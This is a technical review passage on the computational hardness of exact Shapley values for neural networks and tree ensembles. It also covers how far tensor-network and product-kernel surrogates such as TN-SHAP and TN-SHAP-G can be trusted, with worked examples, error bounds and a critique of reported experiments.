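Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact Shapley values for networks are hard to compute even with a single background point, when each coalition's value takes just one model run. Their proof uses weighted voting, in which each voter has a number of votes and a proposal passes if the votes for it reach a quota. Suppose three voters have 4, 4 and 2 votes. With a quota of 6, any two of them can pass a proposal, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With a quota of 7, the third voter never affects the result and has a value of 0. Deciding whether a voter never affects the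 result is coNP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. A network can compute the result of such a vote, so finding its exact Shapley values would also settle whether a voter ever affects the result.

The table gives their main results and earlier ones they cite. "Data sample" means the distribution is a finite list of inputs, and a dash means their summary gives no result.

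| Model | One background point | Independent features | Data sample, interventional | Data sample, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that average | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Sigmoid networks | Not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard | Not polynomial unless P = NP | – |
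| Recurrent ReLU networks with yes-or-no output | coNP-hard | NP-hard | coNP-hard | – |

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time. The proof for these networks with independent inputs again uses efficiency. If every input is equally likely, the Shapley values give the share of inputs for which the network outputs yes, and therefore show whether any such input exists. Marzouk and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is already NP-hard.

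How hard it is to compute exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble depends on the ensemble's final step. If the ensemble averages its trees, each tree's Shapley values can be computed separately and then averaged. If the trees vote, the ensemble compares a sum with a threshold, and the problem becomes hard, as it does when a sigmoid turns log-odds into a probability.

The last column shows that when the distribution is a data sample, exact observational values are NP-hard to compute even for linear regression, while interventional values take polynomial time. The hardness result concerns averages over data points that match the known features exactly. RKHS-SHAP's embedding weights define a different value function, so the proof does not cover it, but the result is a reason to doubt that an exact shortcut exists for RKHS-SHAP's observational values.

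### What hardness leaves open

The proofs rule out fast exact methods for whole classes of models, assuming that P is not equal to NP, but useful approximations are still possible. Permutation sampling, with a new random background point for each order, estimates interventional values without bias. If a network's output is between 0 and 1, each recorded change is between −1 and 1, so 10,000 independent orders give a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of the network or its number of features.

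Sampling cannot reliably distinguish a tiny value from zero. If a feature among 50 changes the output from 0 to 1 in only one coalition of 25 others, its Shapley value is about $3\times10^{-16}$. Randomly sampled orders would almost never include that coalition, though a practical explanation is unlikely to depend on it. A method that guarantees small relative error must distinguish such values from zero, which is the same as deciding whether a voter ever matters. Providing that guarantee for recurrent ReLU networks is therefore as hard as the voting problem. Marzouk and colleagues leave a systematic study of approximation to future work.

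Hardness also describes the worst case in a class. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a logistic regression whose features are all binary and have equal weights, because with one background point, a coalition's value depends only on how many features of each kind it contains. Trained networks may have less obvious structure that makes the computation easier, but nobody can assume this in advance.

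Some restrictions on a network's architecture are enough for an exact polynomial-time method. Marzouk and colleagues studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, and computed interventional values. Limiting the depth does not help, because the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Limiting the width does. Their method rewrites the network as a chain of small arrays, called a tensor train, in time of order

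$$R^W\times\text{a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs},$$

where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the largest number of matching inputs that any neuron needs before it switches on. With $R=5$ and $W=5$, the first factor is 3,125. With $W=50$, it is about $10^{35}$. The result therefore covers very narrow networks of any depth, but it gives no practical method for the wide layers that most networks have.

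Hardness also limits how networks can be rewritten as sums of products. If a fast procedure could convert every sigmoid network into an exactly equal sum of products, QuadraSHAP could compute the network's interventional Shapley values in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Exact conversion must therefore be slow for some networks, perhaps because it needs a huge number of products. A shorter sum could still approximate the network, but its exact Shapley values would describe the approximation rather than the network.

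## How far can a structured stand-in be trusted?

If a network lacks a convenient sum-of-products form, one can fit a surrogate that has such a form and compute the surrogate's exact Shapley values. This is fast and adds no sampling error, so accuracy depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network. For interventional values, the surrogate and the network must agree on both hybrid inputs and ordinary data, but most measures of fit cover only ordinary data.

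### From sums of products to tensor networks

A product-kernel model adds up products that have one factor per feature. A single index, the number of the training point, runs through all the factors. A tensor network has several indices instead, each shared by only a few features. In the simplest kind, a tensor train, the features form a chain and each contributes a matrix that depends on its value:

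$$f(x)=A_1(x_1)\,A_2(x_2)\cdots A_d(x_d).$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the result is a number. The bond dimension is the size of the matrices, which is the number of values a shared index can take. If the middle matrices are all diagonal, the formula is a sum of products. A product-kernel model with $n$ training points is a sum of $n$ products, so it is a tensor train with bond dimension at most $n$.

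Allowing other matrices can shorten the formula enormously. Consider

$$f(x)=(1+x_1x_2)(1+x_3x_4)\cdots(1+x_{19}x_{20}).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1,024 products, and no shorter sum of products equals this function. A tensor train needs a bond dimension of only 2, because each feature interacts only with its neighbour. But if the features are reordered so that all the odd-numbered ones come first, the middle of the chain has to carry information about ten pairs at once, and the bond dimension rises to 1,024.

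### How TN-SHAP works

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) introduces TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network $g$ to a model and explains $g$. It represents each feature as a short vector called a lift, $(\varphi_i(x_i),\,1)$, where $\varphi_i$ can be the feature itself, a list of its powers or the output of a small neural network. The tensor network is linear in each lift when the others are fixed, but it can be highly nonlinear in the original features.

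The method removes a feature by replacing its lift with $(0,1)$. If the data are standardised and $\varphi_i(x_i)=x_i$, this sets the feature to its mean. The paper defines coalition values as averages over the data, but this step uses one reference value per feature, like an interventional value computed with a single background point.

To find the Shapley value of feature $i$, TN-SHAP multiplies the lifts of the other features by small diagonal matrices called selectors. These turn each lift into

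$$\big(t\,\varphi_j(x_j),\;1+t\big)=t\,\big(\varphi_j(x_j),1\big)+(0,1),$$

which is $t$ times the present feature plus the absent one. Since $g$ is linear in each lift, expanding it gives every coalition once, multiplied by $t$ to the power of the coalition's size. Let $G_i(t)$ be the surrogate's output with feature $i$ present minus its output with feature $i$ absent. Then

$$G_i(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}m_s\,t^s,\qquad m_s=\sum_{|S|=s,\ i\notin S}\Delta_i(S).$$

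The coefficients $m_s$ are the totals that the Shapley formula needs, and $d$ values of $t$ are enough to recover them by polynomial interpolation.

In the earlier credit example, income adds 20 points on its own and 40 when added after age, so $G(t)=20+40t$. Evaluating $G$ at $t=0$ and $t=1$ gives 20 and 60. Interpolation recovers the coefficients 20 and 40, and their average is the Shapley value, 30.

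Each value of $t$ takes two evaluations of $g$, so one feature takes $2d$ evaluations and all $d$ features take $2d^2$. With 50 features, that is 5,000 evaluations instead of a sum over about $10^{15}$ coalitions. For chains and trees, the time per evaluation grows polynomially with the bond dimension. Other shapes can be much harder, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for general tensor networks.

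### Is the interpolation stable?

Mohammadi and colleagues object that recovering polynomial coefficients means solving an ill-conditioned linear system, which can magnify small errors. To limit this, TN-SHAP uses Chebyshev nodes, which cluster near the ends of the interval, as its values of $t$, and solves the system with a numerically stable factorisation.

Chebyshev nodes keep the fitted polynomial accurate between the nodes, but its coefficients can still be very sensitive to small errors. A polynomial of degree 9 that stays between −1 and 1 on the unit interval can have coefficients whose absolute values add up to 3.9 million. This is harmless with ten features, because computers usually store about 16 digits. At degree 49, the total can reach about $10^{37}$, and rounding errors can overwhelm the answer.

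It is better to skip the coefficients. If the selector scales only the first entry, giving $(t\varphi_j,1)$, then $G_i(t)$ is the average marginal contribution when every other feature is included with probability $t$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, by Owen's formula. In the credit example, $G(t)=20+20t$, which integrates to 30. Mohammadi and colleagues extend QuadraSHAP to tensor networks by replacing interpolation with quadrature.

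The two selectors are easy to confuse. TN-SHAP's published pseudocode uses the integration selector with the interpolation weights, which would wrongly give income a value of 20. The derivation in the paper's appendix uses the correct selector.

### What the experiments measured

Heidari and colleagues tested TN-SHAP mainly on neural networks with three hidden layers, trained to predict concrete strength, building energy use and diabetes progression. For each group of 100 neighbouring inputs, they fitted one tree-shaped surrogate with bond dimension 16. Each fit used about 250 runs of the network, while enumerating the coalitions of a single diabetes input takes 1,024 runs.

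Accuracy here is the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The table gives the diabetes results, with times per explanation. KernelSHAP-IQ is a version of KernelSHAP that also estimates interactions.

| Method | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Time for single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 | 2.8 ms, or 68 ms with fitting |
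| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 model runs | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 | 87.5 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model runs | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 | 635 ms |

A cosine of 0.994 is good, but even after the best possible rescaling it leaves an error equal to 11% of the length of the estimated vector. Estimates of interactions are much less accurate. Giving each feature a lift with four learned outputs instead of one raised the similarity to 0.79 for pairs and 0.30 for triples, but eight outputs lowered it again.

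The paper's abstract reports speed-ups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ. In the table, TN-SHAP is 31 to 227 times faster for single features, excluding the time spent fitting the surrogate. Including each explanation's share of that time reduces the speed-up to between 1.3 and 9 times, so the method saves a lot of time only if many explanations share a surrogate.

The accuracy comparison also has a problem. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP-IQ should be exact with 10,000 model runs, but its similarity to the reference values stays at 0.992. Three other sampling methods level off at the same figure. Most likely, the sampling methods filled in absent features differently from the reference calculation. If so, the comparison understates their accuracy.

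Heidari and colleagues do not tabulate how well the surrogates fitted these three networks, so the results cannot show how fit relates to attribution error. Their tests on artificial functions do report both:

| Function explained | Features | Surrogate fit ($R^2$) | Attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random multilinear, bond dimension 2 | 4 | 0.96 | $R^2$ of −0.45 |
| Random multilinear, bond dimension 16 | 4 | 1.00 | $R^2$ of 0.95 |
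| Degree-10 polynomial | 50 | 0.90 | 64% of important features found |
| Squared exponential | 50 | 0.98 | 85% found |
| Squared exponential | 100 | 1.00 | 98% found |

Heidari and colleagues attribute the negative score to the metric, because the single-feature Shapley values varied little in that test and small errors looked large by comparison. That explanation is fair, but it also means a surrogate can capture 96% of a function's variance and still miss the part that determines its Shapley values.

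### The error bound

As shown earlier, if every coalition value of the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the network's, every Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the network's. The bound doubles because each marginal contribution is a difference between two coalition values. Heidari and colleagues prove this bound for TN-SHAP and extend it to interactions. An interaction among $k$ features combines $2^k$ coalition values at a time, so its bound is $2^k\varepsilon$.

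The bound for single features cannot be improved. If the surrogate is too high by $\varepsilon$ whenever feature $i$ is present and too low by $\varepsilon$ whenever it is absent, the error is exactly $2\varepsilon$. Smaller errors can still matter. In the credit example, the model's score is 30 with only income known and 20 with only age known. An error of 5 points in each score could make both 25. The Shapley values of income and age would then both be 25 instead of the correct 30 and 20.

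### Why a good fit on ordinary data is not enough

The bound requires agreement on every coalition, and most coalitions of an interventional game produce hybrid inputs. If two features nearly always move together, the data contain almost no information about what happens when only one changes.

For example, suppose a network returns feature 1 unchanged. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Consider two surrogates:

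$$g_1(x)=11x_1-10x_2,\qquad g_2(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2).$$

On ordinary data, the typical error of $g_1$ is 0.01, for an $R^2$ of 0.9999, and the error of $g_2$ is even smaller. Now explain the input $(2,2)$, with absent features set to 0:

| Model | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $g_1$ | 22 | −20 | 2 | 22 | −20 |
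| $g_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three models make the same prediction for this input, yet $g_1$ gives Shapley values that are wrong by 20. A penalty on large weights would rule out $g_1$, but it would favour $g_2$, which gives half the credit to a feature the network does not use. The tangent-kernel surrogates discussed earlier have the same weakness, since their tests also compared outputs on ordinary data.

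Observational values are much safer in this respect. They average the model over inputs that follow the data distribution, and averaging cannot increase the mean squared error. Over the whole dataset, the typical error of any coalition value is therefore at most the surrogate's typical prediction error, and the typical error of a Shapley value is at most twice that, which is 0.02 for $g_1$. But the fast exact methods for sums of products and tensor networks compute interventional values or values with a single reference point. And as with tangent kernels, an estimator that uses outputs only at real data points does not need a surrogate.

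TN-SHAP adds $2d^2$ probes to the fitting data to cover inputs that ordinary data would miss. In each probe, one feature is fully present or absent and the others are partly present. A network cannot take a partly present feature as input, so the probe has to use some value between the reference and the actual one. Suppose a network squares its input, the actual value is 2 and the reference is 0. The output at the halfway point is 1, while the average of the outputs with the feature present and absent is 2. Unless the lift accounts for this curvature, fitting the surrogate to such probes gives it the wrong coalition values.

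### Fitting the coalition values directly

A more direct remedy is to train the surrogate on coalition values. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) does this for models that take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The nodes are the players. A coalition's value is the model's output when the nodes in the coalition keep their features and the others receive the graph's average features. The surrogate's only input is which nodes are in the coalition.

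Its tensor network has the same shape as the graph, so neighbouring nodes share an index. This suits models in which nodes interact mainly with their neighbours. The authors prove a general limit on such compression. For any cut that divides the graph in two, the coalition values can be arranged in a table, with one side's coalitions as rows and the other's as columns. The product of the bond dimensions across the cut must be at least the rank of that table. The same principle explains why reordering the features in the chain of pairs raised its bond dimension to 1,024.

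The surrogates were tested on graph neural networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the surrogates' attributions had a cosine similarity to those from exact enumeration of 0.993 for single nodes and 0.969 for pairs. About 50 model runs were enough to reach 0.95 on single nodes, while permutation sampling needed 500.

The authors recommend the surrogate's $R^2$ on held-out coalitions as a guide to attribution accuracy, and the two did rise together during training. But across different settings, the relationship is weaker:

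| Setting | $R^2$ on held-out coalitions | Similarity, single nodes | Similarity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent nodes get average features | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| Absent nodes get features of all ones | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Graph transformer | 0.524 | 0.915 | – |

The second setting has a better fit than the first, but its interactions are less accurate. The graph transformer, whose attention connects distant nodes, has a poor fit but still yields fairly accurate single-node values. Since $R^2$ averages over coalitions and mixes all orders of interaction, a surrogate can score well by capturing large effects even if it misses small ones.

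The choice of training coalitions matters too. For triples of connected nodes, adding coalitions that differ in exactly those nodes raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.91. This also enlarged the training set from about 156 to 282 coalitions, but uniform sampling with a matched number of coalitions reached 0.75, so both the number and the selection of coalitions contributed.

Each surrogate explains only one graph, so reusing it has limited value. For a single explanation, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds on average, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph neural networks. TN-SHAP-G was faster on most graphs only after 50 queries about the same graph, although one could store GraphSHAP-IQ's exact answer after the first query. A faster version of TN-SHAP-G trained in about four seconds and matched GraphSHAP-IQ's total time after roughly five queries.

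The case for TN-SHAP-G is stronger on large graphs, where GraphSHAP-IQ runs out of memory. On protein graphs with up to about 600 nodes, the surrogate's $R^2$ stayed above 0.8, but exact Shapley values are unavailable for comparison at that size. The authors also report that the surrogate's Shapley values add up to the correct total almost perfectly, but this does not show whether the surrogate divides the total correctly among the nodes.

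### When the stand-in is exact

If a tensor train equals the model, $\varepsilon$ is zero and fidelity is no longer a concern. Marzouk and colleagues convert decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks exactly into tensor trains. They do the same for binarized networks by writing each layer as a grid of small arrays and merging the layers from the output backward, but this is practical only for very narrow networks.

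Their method also handles absent features more flexibly than TN-SHAP does. It accepts any background distribution that can be represented as a tensor train, including independent features, Markov chains and any finite data sample. For each feature, a small array passes the model the explained value if the feature is in the coalition, and a value from the background distribution otherwise. A third tensor train holds the Shapley weights, and combining the three gives exact interventional values.

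The calculation runs well in parallel because neighbouring matrices in a chain can be multiplied in pairs. A chain of 1,000 features needs about ten rounds instead of 999 successive multiplications. But the matrices are large because their size is the product of the bond dimensions of the model, the distribution and the train of Shapley weights, and the last of these is $d^2$. With 50 features, independent background data and a model of bond dimension 16, the combined matrices have 40,000 rows and columns, although many entries are zero. Quadrature avoids the factor of $d^2$ because it needs no tensor for the weights.

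### The missing test for product kernels

Product-kernel surrogates seem the most natural way to extend RKHS-SHAP along these lines. One would run the network on a set of inputs, fit a kernel ridge regression with a product kernel to its outputs, and use QuadraSHAP to compute the surrogate's exact interventional Shapley values. No published study appears to have tested this on a neural network. Mohammadi and colleagues explain models that already have product form, and Heidari and colleagues cite RKHS-SHAP and product-kernel methods as related work but do not compare their method with them.

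A useful test would start with networks of about ten features, where the correct answer is available. With 100 background points, exact interventional values for one input take about 102,400 runs of the network, or roughly ten seconds at 10,000 runs a second. The test should use the same background data for every method and report:

- the surrogate's error on ordinary held-out data and, separately, on held-out hybrid inputs
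- the largest coalition-value error for each coalition size, in the units of the network's output
- the error of the Shapley values in those same units, as well as their cosine similarity
- all network runs and computing time, including those used to fit the surrogate

The evaluation should also compare surrogates fitted with and without hybrid inputs, on data with weak and strong dependence between features. Adding hybrids to the fitting data does not change the sum-of-products form, so exact computation is still possible. Paired KernelSHAP and the tree-adjusted estimator of Witter and colleagues would be suitable baselines, with the same number of network runs.

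The surrogate may not need to be very accurate if one corrects its Shapley values by sampling, as Witter and colleagues do with trees. Heidari and Rabusseau mention this option for tensor networks but leave it to future work. The samples are used to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the network's game and the surrogate's. If the marginal contributions in that difference have a tenth of the standard deviation of those in the network's game, permutation sampling needs only a hundredth as many samples for the same precision.

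The correction would also fix the misleading surrogate $g_1$. The difference between the network and $g_1$ is $-10x_1+10x_2$, which has no interactions, so every order of adding the features gives the same contributions. A single random order therefore recovers the corrections of −20 and +20 exactly.
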